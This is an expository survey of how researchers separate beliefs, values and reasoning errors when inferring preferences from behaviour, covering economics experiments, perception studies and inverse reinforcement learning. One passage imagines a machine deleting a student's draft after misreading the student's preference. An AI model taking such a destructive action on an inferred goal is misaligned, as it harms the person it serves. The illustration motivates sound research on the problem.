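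The model's success in Mexico is better evidence for its predictions than for its account of why parents chose as they did. To forecast the effect of a subsidy, an economist has to know what the subsidy will leave unchanged. That might include both a parent's love of learning and a parent's mistaken belief about the benefits of school. The economist could combine the two into a single number for how strongly the family favours school, and the forecast would be right as long as neither changed. The forecast would be wrong if the government started a campaign to correct the belief.

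### What past behaviour can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask to what extent an observer who doesn't know an agent's beliefs about how the world works can predict its choices after the environment changes. They have AI systems in mind, but the mathematics applies to any agent that acts as if it were maximizing expected utility under its own causal model of the world.

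In the basic case, the observer knows a great deal. They can see the utility Y of each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and know the probability of every outcome of every decision in the familiar environment. They also assume that the agent is grounded, which means that

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d.

V stands for all the variables in the model, P_d for their true probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities the agent believes. A grounded agent is therefore exactly right about what its decisions lead to in the familiar environment. But it may be wrong about why, which can matter when something changes.

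Suppose someone intervenes to fix a variable Z at the value z. In cases where Z would have been z anyway, nothing changes, so the observer knows what the agent expects. In all other cases, the agent might expect any outcome from 0 to 1. To rule out a decision d*, the observer has to find another decision d that would be better even if every unknown case went against d and in favour of d*. When the agent has no further information about the case, this condition is

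P_d(z)E_d[Y | z] − (P_d*(z)E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)) > 0.

The first term is the least d could be worth to the agent, and the part in brackets is the most d* could be worth. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient. If it fails, some causal model fits everything the observer has seen and makes d* at least as good as d.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart. Types 1 and 4 naturally have blood pressure at level 1, and the rest have it at level 0. The AI must now treat patients who are taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatment works for each type under each of two causal models the AI might have.

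| Patient type | Natural level | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |

Without the drug, the models agree completely, and B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%. With the drug, B works for 80% and A for 20% according to the first model, so the AI would choose B. According to the second model, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so the AI would choose A.

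Under this condition, the observer can't rule out either choice. Among the 40% of patients who are naturally at level 1, B works for all and A for half, which gives B a lead of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 across the whole population. The other 60% of cases are unknown. If they all favoured A, B's lead would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If they all favoured B, A's lead would be −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The observer could rule out A only if B's lead were above zero in the first case, and B only if A's lead were above zero in the second. If 90% of patients were naturally at level 1 and they again gave B a lead of 0.2 across the whole population, the unknown cases could reduce it only to 0.1, and the observer could rule out A.

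The observer knows the AI's values throughout this example, so all the uncertainty is about its beliefs. It grows if the observer knows less:

- If the AI's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 (in a standard measure called total variation), the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88.
- If the AI pursues its own idea of health, and this agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of the cases that the measure counts as healthy, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82.
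- If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, both bounds are −1, which is no information at all.

The observer can narrow the bounds by watching the agent in other environments where someone has fixed some of the same variables. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can never rule out any decision.

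### From artificial agents to people

Grounding is a reasonable assumption for a machine that has tried both treatments thousands of times, but much less so for a person choosing a career or deciding whether to have children. Even Ben, who buys water regularly, is wrong by a factor of ten if the true risk of contamination is 0.02. An observer also usually can't see how much a person values each outcome, or assume that the person will choose the best option given their own values and beliefs.

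The negative result therefore applies to people more easily than the positive one. Each assumption the observer gives up adds to the set of models the person might have, which can widen the bounds but not narrow them. If behaviour alone isn't enough to predict what the medical AI will do, the same kind of data isn't enough to predict what a person will do when they may have false beliefs, unknown values and poor reasoning. To rule out one of a person's options, an observer must first justify some limit on the person's errors.

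This is compatible with Centaur's success on some unfamiliar tasks. The bounds allow for every causal model that fits the data, even implausible ones, while Centaur's forecasts also rely on new situations resembling old ones and on people resembling one another. These additional assumptions are often reasonable, but the card-sorting test shows that they can fail. An observer can also ask people what they expect the drug to do, which provides a different kind of evidence.

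### Predicting someone and helping them

Suppose a forecaster overcame all these difficulties and had unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls using this table to work out what the person wants, even approximately, the "easy goal inference problem". It is easy only in that the forecaster doesn't have to collect data or limit computation, and Christiano considers it far from solved.

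The model's predictions here are already perfect, so it cannot be improved in the usual way, by making them more accurate. Christiano argues that such a model only allows a machine to imitate the person. To make better decisions than the person, the machine also needs a model of the person's mistakes, so that it can work out which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano doubts that a model of mistakes would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. The two accounts of Dora show that training for accuracy would not produce a model of mistakes either.

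In the money games that Park and colleagues used, the simulations acted more like someone trying to earn as much as possible than the real participants did, which made them less accurate. A participant who gave money away might have been generous or might have misunderstood the rules. A simulation could predict the gift perfectly without showing which was true, but an adviser would need to know.

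A simple assumption about mistakes may be enough in narrow tasks. If a driver heading for the station takes a wrong turn, a navigation system can safely assume the driver still wants to get there. Christiano doubts this approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where people disagree about what a perfect decision would be.

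## Which evidence beyond ordinary choices tells beliefs and values apart?

Ben and Cleo would make the same choice on any bet about the water, because Cleo's greater need for money if it is contaminated offsets her lower estimate of the risk. But if someone asked them how likely contamination was, Ben could answer 20% and Cleo 2%. An observer who trusted these answers could then work out their values from what each pays for tickets and bottles.

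### Asking people for probabilities

Economists inferring preferences from choices usually assumed that people's expectations were correct, which left only the preferences to find. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that this had led to "a crisis of credibility", because researchers could rarely defend the assumption. For example, one study of why young people stay in education assumed that male students expected to earn the average income of earlier students in the same field, whatever their ability. Another assumed that students took their ability into account and forecast correctly. If young people in fact ignore their ability, a researcher who assumes they use it may wrongly conclude that they don't care how much they earn. Manski also pointed out that labour economists still disagree about the financial returns to schooling, so it is hard to see how teenagers could all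 have worked them out.

In Manski's second example, the ultimatum game, a proposer offers another player part of a sum of money. If the other player accepts, they split it as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half. This could be because they value fairness, as many economists inferred, or because they are selfish and fear that a lower offer would be refused. The table applies the example to a sum of 10, where c is the offer. A selfish proposer cares only about their own money, and a fair one tries to maximize the product of the two players' payoffs.

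| Chance of acceptance the proposer expects | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + c/10, up to 1 | 2.50 | 5 |
| c/(10 − c), up to 1 | 5 | 5 |
| c/10 | 5 | 6.67 |

Four of the six types offer half. Asking proposers what they expect would separate the selfish from the fair in the first and third rows, but not in the second, where both offer half for different reasons. A researcher could separate those two with the dictator game, in which the other player has to accept the offer, so the proposer's expectations no longer matter.

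Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population Using Experimental Decisions*, used the ultimatum and dictator games with a representative panel of Dutch adults. In the ultimatum game, 377 proposers each divided 10 euros, and 335 responders said which of eight possible offers they would accept. The researchers left out the even split, so the most equal offers were 4.50 and 5.50. After choosing, each proposer estimated how many people out of 100 would accept or reject each offer. Another 260 people made offers in the dictator game.

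In a simplified version of their model, an offer is worth

Q × (own money − α × amount behind − δ × amount ahead),

where Q is the proposer's own estimate of the chance of acceptance, and α and δ measure how much they mind having less or more than the other player. Suppose a proposer thinks an offer of 4.50 has a 90% chance of acceptance. If they care only about money, it is worth 0.9 × 5.50 = 4.95 to them. Offering 1.50 would leave them 8.50 if accepted, so they will prefer to offer 4.50 only if they think the lower offer has less than a 58% chance. If δ is 0.5, the two offers are equally attractive once accepted, and the proposer will choose whichever is more likely to be accepted. Knowing Q therefore shows how much of a generous offer fear of refusal can explain.

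The proposers' estimates differed substantially from the true acceptance rates. Bellemare and colleagues compared their model with one that assumed every proposer knew the true rates. For proposers under 35, the second model overpredicted the share of 1.50 offers by almost 11 percentage points and underpredicted the share of 4.50 offers by 7.5 points.

The dictator game was a harder test because the researchers had not used its data to estimate either model. It also changes what the proposer expects, but presumably not their values. The model with measured beliefs predicted the distribution of gifts quite well, though it predicted too few gifts of 4.50 and too many of 5.50. The model with assumed beliefs predicted that 67.1% of people would give nothing and that almost nobody would give 4.50, which was the most common gift. That model had apparently treated a real dislike of inequality as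 fear of refusal.

The estimates also suggest that people made similar offers for different reasons. Young, highly educated people seem to have offered about half because they expected low offers to be rejected, while older and less educated people did so because they disliked unequal outcomes. The groups' beliefs did not differ significantly. A researcher who saw only the ultimatum offers might have concluded that the groups had the same values.

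These results depend on how well people's answers describe the beliefs they act on. Bellemare and colleagues asked 195 proposers how many people would accept each offer and the other 182 how many would reject it. The first group's answers implied lower chances of acceptance, except for offers near half, where the difference was small. The researchers assumed that the two wordings biased the answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, because they could not tell from the answers alone how large each bias was. They asked the questions after proposers had made their offers, to avoid influencing the offers, but some proposers may then have exaggerated the risk of rejection to justify their choices.

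Some evidence suggests that people act on the beliefs they report. Bellemare and colleagues cite an experiment by Nyarko and Schotter with repeated two-player games, in which players' choices fitted their stated beliefs better than beliefs the researchers inferred from earlier play. But people may not have an exact probability in mind, so Manski suggests letting them give a range. If Ann says that the risk is between 1% and 4%, her price of 2 for the bottle implies that L is between 50 and 200. This is much less precise than the true figure of 100, but it still rules out Ben's 10.

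Even perfectly measured beliefs would not show exactly which values a person has. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that some people may accept an unequal split because they care about the total payout, and that their experiment cannot separate this motive from a tolerance of inequality. They also assume that proposers maximise expected utility apart from random errors. If proposers made a systematic mistake, researchers using the model could mistake it for a value.

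Jayson Lusk, Ted Schroeder and Glynn Tonsor applied the same approach to food in *Distinguishing beliefs from preferences in food choice* (2014). A shopper may pay extra for a label because they care unusually strongly about safety, or because they are unusually confident that the label means the food is safe. Using data from three experiments, Lusk, Schroeder and Tonsor showed that accounting for measured beliefs can substantially change the conclusions drawn about preferences. The distinction matters to a regulator because better information could change what a shopper buys if the purchase depends on confidence in the label, without changing what the shopper values.

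### Telling people something new

Another approach is to change what people believe and see how their choices respond. Suppose the water company announces that the risk of contamination is 0.1. If Ann and Ben both believe it, Ann will now pay up to 0.1 × 100 = 10 for a bottle, and Ben up to 0.1 × 10 = 1. Both paid 2 before, so the most Ann will pay has risen and the most Ben will pay has fallen.

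If q is the risk in the notice, the price before is pL and the price after is qL. An observer can therefore calculate

L = (price after)/q and p = q × (price before)/(price after).

This method works without anyone reporting a belief, but only if buyers read and believe the notice. Suppose another buyer, Eli, has the same belief and values as Ann but throws the notice away unread. He still pays 2, so he looks like someone who already believed the risk was 0.1 and puts the loss at 20.

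| Buyer | Pays before | Pays after | Calculated loss | Calculated earlier belief | True loss | True earlier belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Someone who already believed the notice | 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Eli | 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 |

If the risk really is 0.1, this mistake could lead a friend to serve Eli badly. The friend would think a bottle was worth only 2 to Eli and wouldn't buy it at a price of 5, although it would save Eli an expected loss of 10. A buyer who half-trusts the notice would also mislead the observer.

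The observer can check for this by asking buyers what they believe after the notice, or by offering them the ticket that pays 1 if the water is contaminated. Eli will still pay only 0.02 for the ticket, while Ann will now pay 0.1.

A notice can even separate Ben from Cleo, because it gives them the same odds, whereas the test kit considered earlier left Ben's odds 12.25 times Cleo's. Cleo's money is worth 12.25 times as much to her if the water is contaminated, so at a risk of 0.1 each unit she spends has an expected worth of 0.9 + 0.1 × 12.25 = 2.125. The bottle saves her an expected loss of 12.25, so she will pay up to 12.25/2.125 ≈ 5.76, while Ben will pay up to 1.

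She will also pay 1.225/2.125 ≈ 0.58 for the ticket, although she has just heard that the chance of winning is 0.1. If the observer is sure that she accepts the notice, this price shows that money is worth more to her when the water is contaminated, and by how much. But her choices can't show that she accepts it, because someone with Ben's values who believed the risk was 0.58 despite the notice would pay the same prices as Cleo.

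Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar dealt with the problem of trust by measuring beliefs before and after giving people information. In *Determinants of College Major Choice* (2015), they asked New York University students what they expected to earn with different majors and how likely they were to choose each one. They then told the students what people with those majors actually earned, and asked again.

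A simple model shows why two sets of answers are better than one. Suppose a student's log odds of choosing economics over history are

t + b × e,

where t is how much more the student likes economics, e is how much more they expect to earn with it (in logarithms), and b is how much earnings matter to them. Comparing different students can give the wrong value for b, because those who like economics may also expect to do well in it. But if the information changes e and leaves t alone, subtracting the first log odds from the second removes t:

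change in log odds = b × change in e.

For example, suppose the information raises e by 0.2, and the student's chance of choosing economics rises from 20% to 22%. The log odds rise by about 0.12, so b is about 0.6. Eli's counterpart here would be a student who ignored the information. This student's e would not change, so nobody would mistake them for a student who doesn't care about money.

Wiswall and Zafar found that expected earnings and perceived ability affected students' choice of major, but that differences in taste mattered most. They also found that ignoring the connection between tastes and expected earnings makes earnings look more important than they are. These results concern the majors students said they would probably choose, which may differ from the ones they eventually took.

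The method also assumes that new information changes only the beliefs the researcher measures. Learning that economists are well paid might also make a student think the subject is more prestigious, for example. Ben might believe the notice about the water completely, but it could also make illness more vivid to him. If his dread rose from 10 to 15, he would pay 1.50 after the notice, and the observer would wrongly calculate that he had always put the loss at 15 and had previously put the risk at 0.13.

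### Riskless copies of lotteries

Giving a person information is less useful when the dispute is about their reasoning. Dora already knows what is in the bottle by the till and what it costs, so telling her won't show whether the display tricks her or pleases her. A researcher could instead give people a task whose right answer doesn't depend on their tastes, and see whether they make the same choices in it.

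Economists have long faced a version of this dispute about gambling. People tend to pay more than $2.50 for a 10% chance of $25, and less than $22.50 for a 90% chance. For losses, the pattern reverses. These tendencies are called the fourfold pattern. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, attributes them to people giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The theory also includes loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. The probability weighting and the loss aversion could each reflect what people want, or could be a mistake.

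In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) uses what he calls deterministic mirrors of lotteries. A lottery is a set of 100 boxes, such as 90 that contain $25 and 10 that contain nothing, and the participant receives the contents of one box picked at random. Its mirror has the same boxes but pays their average, $22.50, for certain. Attitudes to risk can't affect what the mirror is worth, so anyone who values it at less than $22.50 is making a mistake.

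In principle, comparing the two valuations separates taste from error:

value of lottery = average payout + taste for risk + error,

value of mirror = average payout + error.

If someone values the mirror at $20 and the lottery at $18, error lowers their valuation of the lottery by $2.50 and dislike of risk lowers it by another $2. This calculation is correct only if the error is the same in both tasks, so Oprea made them look as alike as possible.

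The main experiment had 184 participants, and 673 people took part across all versions. Participants valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, with the order of the two types randomized. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in one type of task also tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.62). If the patterns came entirely from attitudes to risk, people would show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants did. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value, and that governments should therefore not treat them as preferences when judging whether a policy leaves people better off.

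### Did participants understand the mirrors?

Oprea's experiment would give the same results if people mistook the mirrors for lotteries. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed his data and found that 75% of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In a post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

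Simonsohn also explains how careless answers could produce the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will give $12.50 on average, which is too high for a 10% chance and too low for a 90% chance. If 30% of participants did this and the rest answered perfectly, the average valuations would be $5.50 and $19.50 instead of $2.50 and $22.50, which would look like probability weighting even though nobody was weighting probabilities.

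In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, Oprea (2025) answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no mistakes on the questions, average valuations of mirrors still differ from the correct ones in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and errors on mirrors still predict behaviour in lotteries. He also says that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that participants made far fewer mistakes as they went along. Excluding everyone who made even one mistake would therefore remove many people who understood the task by the time their valuations counted.

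This reply shows that the critics' median hides a consistent tendency, but it doesn't rule out careless answers, which affect averages more than medians. Oprea reports that about 75% of the errors are in the direction prospect theory predicts. Random answers would produce at least that share in the fourfold tasks, since 90% of the numbers between $0 and $25 are too high for a 10% chance of winning $25, and 75% are too high for a 25% chance. People who answered carelessly in both types of task would also create a correlation between them.

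A simpler design can avoid this problem. If people choose between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25, random answers push the results towards an even split and can't create a preference for either option. Wu used this design and found that people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. However, Oprea cites an experiment by Vieider in which simple choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries, so this design has not settled the question either.

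*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. The researchers studied people's reluctance to take even small risks, and the common ratio effect, in which people who prefer a certain prize to a larger, riskier one switch when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. They tried to eliminate confusion by emphasising that the riskless tasks involved no risk and, separately, by looking only at tasks that participants had understood. With either method, both patterns remained strong in the risky tasks but became much weaker in the riskless ones. Further analysis suggested that the remaining similarity between risky and riskless choices was not a sign of mistakes in the risky tasks.

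These results make it doubtful that most of what looks like a taste for risk is error. They don't show that people choose well, because the other ways of detecting mistakes have their own weaknesses. Checks of whether people understood the options gave no indication that either pattern came from mistakes, but they also missed many objectively wrong choices in the riskless tasks. Confidence ratings gave the opposite result from the mirrors, and implied that the people who lacked the two patterns were making mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often reported low confidence for other reasons, such as not knowing whether a gamble would pay off or finding two options about equally good.

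They also identify a circularity in the method. The riskless task is supposed to test whether people choose similarly in the two tasks, so researchers can't use that similarity to show that the task is a fair comparison. Researchers need another way to judge whether both tasks invite the same errors.

Part of the dispute is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it for what would be good for the person, while Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, uses it for whatever the person's choices reveal. Wakker accepts that people can make the same mistakes with riskless options but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns they described were rational, and they based the theory on general features of perception that also apply without risk. Oprea says it is "not quite right" that his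 paper rejects prospect theory, which has always been a description of behaviour. In the terms used here, Oprea and Wakker could agree that probability weighting belongs to the planner and not to the person's values. Wakker points out that researchers who take this view can use prospect theory to remove the distortion and estimate what people really want.

A mirror for Dora's shop would need something with a known worth. For example, the shop could put a $1 voucher by the till and a $1.20 voucher on a back shelf, and let her take one. If she took the one by the till, her friend would say the display had cost her 20 cents. Her brother could still reply that the pleasure of picking things up at the till is worth more than 20 cents to her. Oprea's method faces the same objection in principle, but the assumption that people want more money is much more plausible when they are only filling in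 valuations on a screen.

### Expecting one thing or aiming for another

Psychologists who study perception and movement have found a similar ambiguity in much simpler tasks. They often describe a person as combining a prior, which is what the person expects before looking, with what they see, and then acting to minimise a cost. The prior is a belief, and the cost plays the role of a reward function with the sign reversed. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, write the best action as the a that minimises

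∫ ℓ(a, s) p(s | m) ds,

where s is the true state, m is what the person sees, p(s | m) is their belief after seeing it, and ℓ is the cost. Researchers have often assumed that participants adopt the prior and cost that the experiment defines. Straub and colleagues consider this risky, because people may bring their own expectations and may also care about things like saving effort. Someone who keeps throwing a ball short of a target may think the target is closer than it is, or may not want to throw harder.

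Different priors and costs can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose a golfer has to judge the distance to a hole in poor light. If both the prior and the error in what the golfer sees follow a bell curve, their best estimate is a weighted average of the distance they see, m, and the distance they expected, μ. Suppose also that they want the ball to stop a distance k past the hole, and that the cost is the square of how far it stops from that point. They will then hit the ball a distance of

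wm + (1 − w)μ + k,

where the weight w is larger when the golfer can see better.

Suppose w is 0.5. One golfer expects holes to be 10 metres away and tries to stop at the hole, so she hits the ball 0.5m + 5 metres. Another expects them to be 8 metres away but aims 1 metre past the hole, because a ball that stops short can't go in. He hits it the same distance, 0.5m + 4 + 1 metres. An observer could not tell which golfer expects longer distances and which prefers to overshoot, however many shots they watched in this light.

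Better light would help tell the two golfers apart. If it raises w to 0.8, the first golfer hits the ball 0.8m + 2 metres and the second 0.8m + 2.6 metres, because the golfer who relied on a different expectation now relies on it less, while the preferred overshoot stays the same. This is much like adding a second environment to identify a reward function, and it also assumes that the change doesn't alter the golfers' expectations or aims.

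Hansem Sohn and Mehrdad Jazayeri used this ambiguity in an experiment, reported in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers* (2021). A prior–cost metamer is a pair of combinations of a prior and a cost, like the two golfers', that call for the same behaviour. Sohn and Jazayeri switched people from one combination to the other during a task. People who had only learned by trial and error which response worked would have no reason to change it, while people who tracked the prior and the cost separately would have to relearn both. Their responses could therefore go wrong for a while, even though the best response hadn't changed.

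The results supported the idea that people keep priors and costs separate when judging intervals of time, but not when adjusting their movements to a rotated view. In the second task, people may have learned only a rule for how to respond. If so, an observer who inferred a prior and a cost from their movements would have drawn a distinction that the people themselves did not make.

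## How well do algorithms infer beliefs and values together?

In laboratory tasks, researchers can change what people expect and watch how they respond. A machine that learns from people often has only a record of what they did, from which it has to infer their values, beliefs and reasoning together. Most methods for doing this follow one recipe. The researcher writes a model of the person in which the reward function R, the beliefs b and the planner (in the narrow sense) each have adjustable settings. They then calculate how likely the observed actions would be under each combination of settings, and apply Bayes' rule:

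P(R, b, plan | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, b, plan) × P(R, b, plan).

The last factor is the prior, which is how plausible the researcher considers each combination before seeing any actions.

Suppose a woman takes a long route to lunch past a noodle shop, finds the shop closed, and eats at a café. She had a 90% chance of taking this route if she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, and a 10% chance otherwise. The table starts from equal priors.

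| She wants | She thinks the noodle shop is | Prior | Chance of the long route | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | Open | 25% | 90% | 75% |
| Noodles | Closed | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| The café | Open | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| The café | Closed | 25% | 10% | 8% |

The observer should be 83% confident that she wanted noodles. An observer who saw the same walk but began 90% sure that she knew the shop was closed should be only 64% confident.

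The prior matters even more when two explanations always predict the same actions. Ann's beliefs and values make every bottle purchase exactly as likely as Ben's do, so observing more purchases will never change the relative probability of the two explanations. Bayes' rule will still produce an answer, but which explanation comes out as more probable will depend only on the researcher's prior.

### False beliefs and temptation

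Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied the recipe to simulated people who might have false beliefs or give in to temptation. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 versus 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 versus 3.23). Someone who discounts this way plans a month ahead to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when the day comes. A naive planner doesn't foresee this change, while a sophisticated planner does and may take a detour to avoid temptation.

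In one example, a person ends up at a donut shop on two days and at a vegetarian café on a third. A model without hyperbolic discounting implies that the person prefers donuts and went to the café by chance. When Evans and colleagues included hyperbolic discounting to allow for temptation, the probability that the person preferred the café was 0.59, even though they had chosen it only once. The probability was higher when the prior gave less weight to very random behaviour.

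Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, after showing them earlier walks that suggested the walker liked the café. People gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This is good evidence that the model's interpretations of behaviour are much like people's, but people could be wrong too. The model also defines a person's preference as whatever they would choose without discounting. Someone who thinks a craving is as real a preference as any other could accept all the model's predictions and still say that the person wanted the donut.

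Many later methods make assumptions that reduce how much they have to infer. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a person's goal and their changing beliefs together, but assumes that the person knows everything about their surroundings. Under this assumption, an observer who can't see everything can use the person's actions to work out the facts, but can never discover that the person is mistaken.

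### Learning beliefs from known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, split the problem into two stages. They first watched people pursue known goals and tried to find which beliefs about the effects of actions would make the behaviour nearly optimal. They then held those beliefs fixed to infer unknown goals.

A single known goal is not enough for the first stage. If someone is trying to reach a door, any action makes sense if they believe that every action leads to the door. Several goals rule this out, because the same action can't lead everywhere. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that when a person is wrong about what an action does, they expect the effect of another available action.

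In simulations, the two-stage method recovered accurate rewards from people with false beliefs. Assuming their beliefs were true produced incorrect rewards. Inferring rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Reddy and colleagues then tested the first stage on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. The players often crashed, and their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. The researchers therefore built an assistant that worked out where a player would expect each action to lead, based on the slower game, and chose the action that would lead there in the real one. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

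The inferred beliefs seem to have been useful, but the players may not have held them. Reddy and colleagues point out that people might know how the world works and still plan with a simpler model because the accurate one takes too much effort to use. The error would then be in their reasoning rather than their beliefs, and the same assistant could still help. The players' goals were already known, so only the simulations tested whether the method can infer values.

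### Learning the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases instead of specifying them in advance. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

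Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner (in the broad sense) so that it could learn any biases in the data. The data came from 12 kinds of simulated people, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones, moving around small maps. In one version, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 maps with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. In the other version, they had no known rewards, so they assumed that people plan fairly well. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

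Shah and colleagues scored the inferred rewards by calculating how much true reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued them. On average, the version with known rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum and the version without them earned 86.4%. The same kind of network earned 79.7% if it assumed that everyone was a noisy maximiser, and 67.0% if it assumed that everyone was a perfect one.

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted people's actions after the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same. The table gives the results for simulated people who planned perfectly.

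| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of the maximum reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation of the best actions | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network first trained to plan perfectly | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network with no such training | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that predicted actions best inferred almost useless rewards, and the one that predicted them worst inferred the best rewards. Several actions were often equally good, and a forecaster had to name the one the person took, which helps explain the low accuracy of the exact calculation. The result in the bottom row is more troubling, because without an assumption that people plan well, nothing forced the network to use the rewards as rewards. It earned the same 2.6% for all 12 kinds of people, which suggests that its rewards contained very little information about what any of them wanted.

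The exact calculation earned only 8.7% when Shah and colleagues applied it to people who planned perfectly but chose noisily.

### Fixing two parts to find the third

A simple formula shows why these methods need so much help. Let w be how many times larger than their own estimate a buyer treats a risk as being. The most they will pay for a bottle of water is then

price = w × p × L.

Ann, Ben and the buyer who exaggerates small risks have different numbers, but each buyer's three numbers multiply to 2. An observer can calculate any one of a buyer's numbers from the price if they know the other two, but not if they know only one.

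The methods described so far follow the same pattern.

| Method | What researchers fix | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Beliefs and reasoning | Values |
| Bellemare and colleagues' study of fairness | Beliefs, by asking, and reasoning | Values |
| Reddy and colleagues, known goals | Values and reasoning | Beliefs |
| Reddy and colleagues, new goals | Beliefs, from the first stage, and reasoning | Values |
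| Shah and colleagues, maps with known rewards | Values | Planner in the broad sense |
| Shah and colleagues, other maps | Planner in the broad sense | Values |

In the bottle example, inferring beliefs, rewards or reasoning requires fixing the other two, but fixing two is not always enough. Reward shaping can leave rewards ambiguous even when beliefs and reasoning are known, and knowing one goal still leaves beliefs ambiguous.

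The two-stage methods also assume that what they learn in the first stage still holds in the second. This is plausible for a pilot using the same controls to land in a new place, but less so for a person who plans meals well and retirement badly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might pass close to a laptop because they don't mind the risk, or because they weren't thinking about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tries to tell these explanations apart by changing the person's reasoning while leaving their values alone. The researchers collect a second set of demonstrations after telling the person which features to attend to. The model has one reward function for both sets, but a separate attention setting for each feature in each set. In the second set, the researchers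 fix attention high for the features they mentioned and low for the rest. If the person now keeps away from the laptop, the model can attribute the earlier route to inattention. The method would go wrong if the instruction made the person think they were supposed to care about the laptop.

### Comparing clips of behaviour

Many machines learn from people's judgments instead of their actions. A person watches two short clips of a machine's behaviour and picks the better one. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that a machine can use these judgments to separate a person's goals from their beliefs, which it can't do from actions alone.

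A partial trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions, from s₀ to s_T. Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways in which people might score one:

- Partial return adds up the rewards in the clip: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ).
- Cumulative advantage adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available: Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)].
- Bootstrapped return adds up the rewards in the clip and the value the person expects after it ends: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T).

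Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In a simplified version, a corridor has six squares, with treasure worth 10 points in square 6, and each step subtracts 1 point. The robot starts in square 2. In clip A it takes one step left, to square 1. In clip B it takes two steps right, to square 4. Someone who thinks the left end is a dead end will prefer B. But someone who wrongly thinks the edges wrap around, so that a robot leaving square 1 on the left arrives in square 6, will prefer A.

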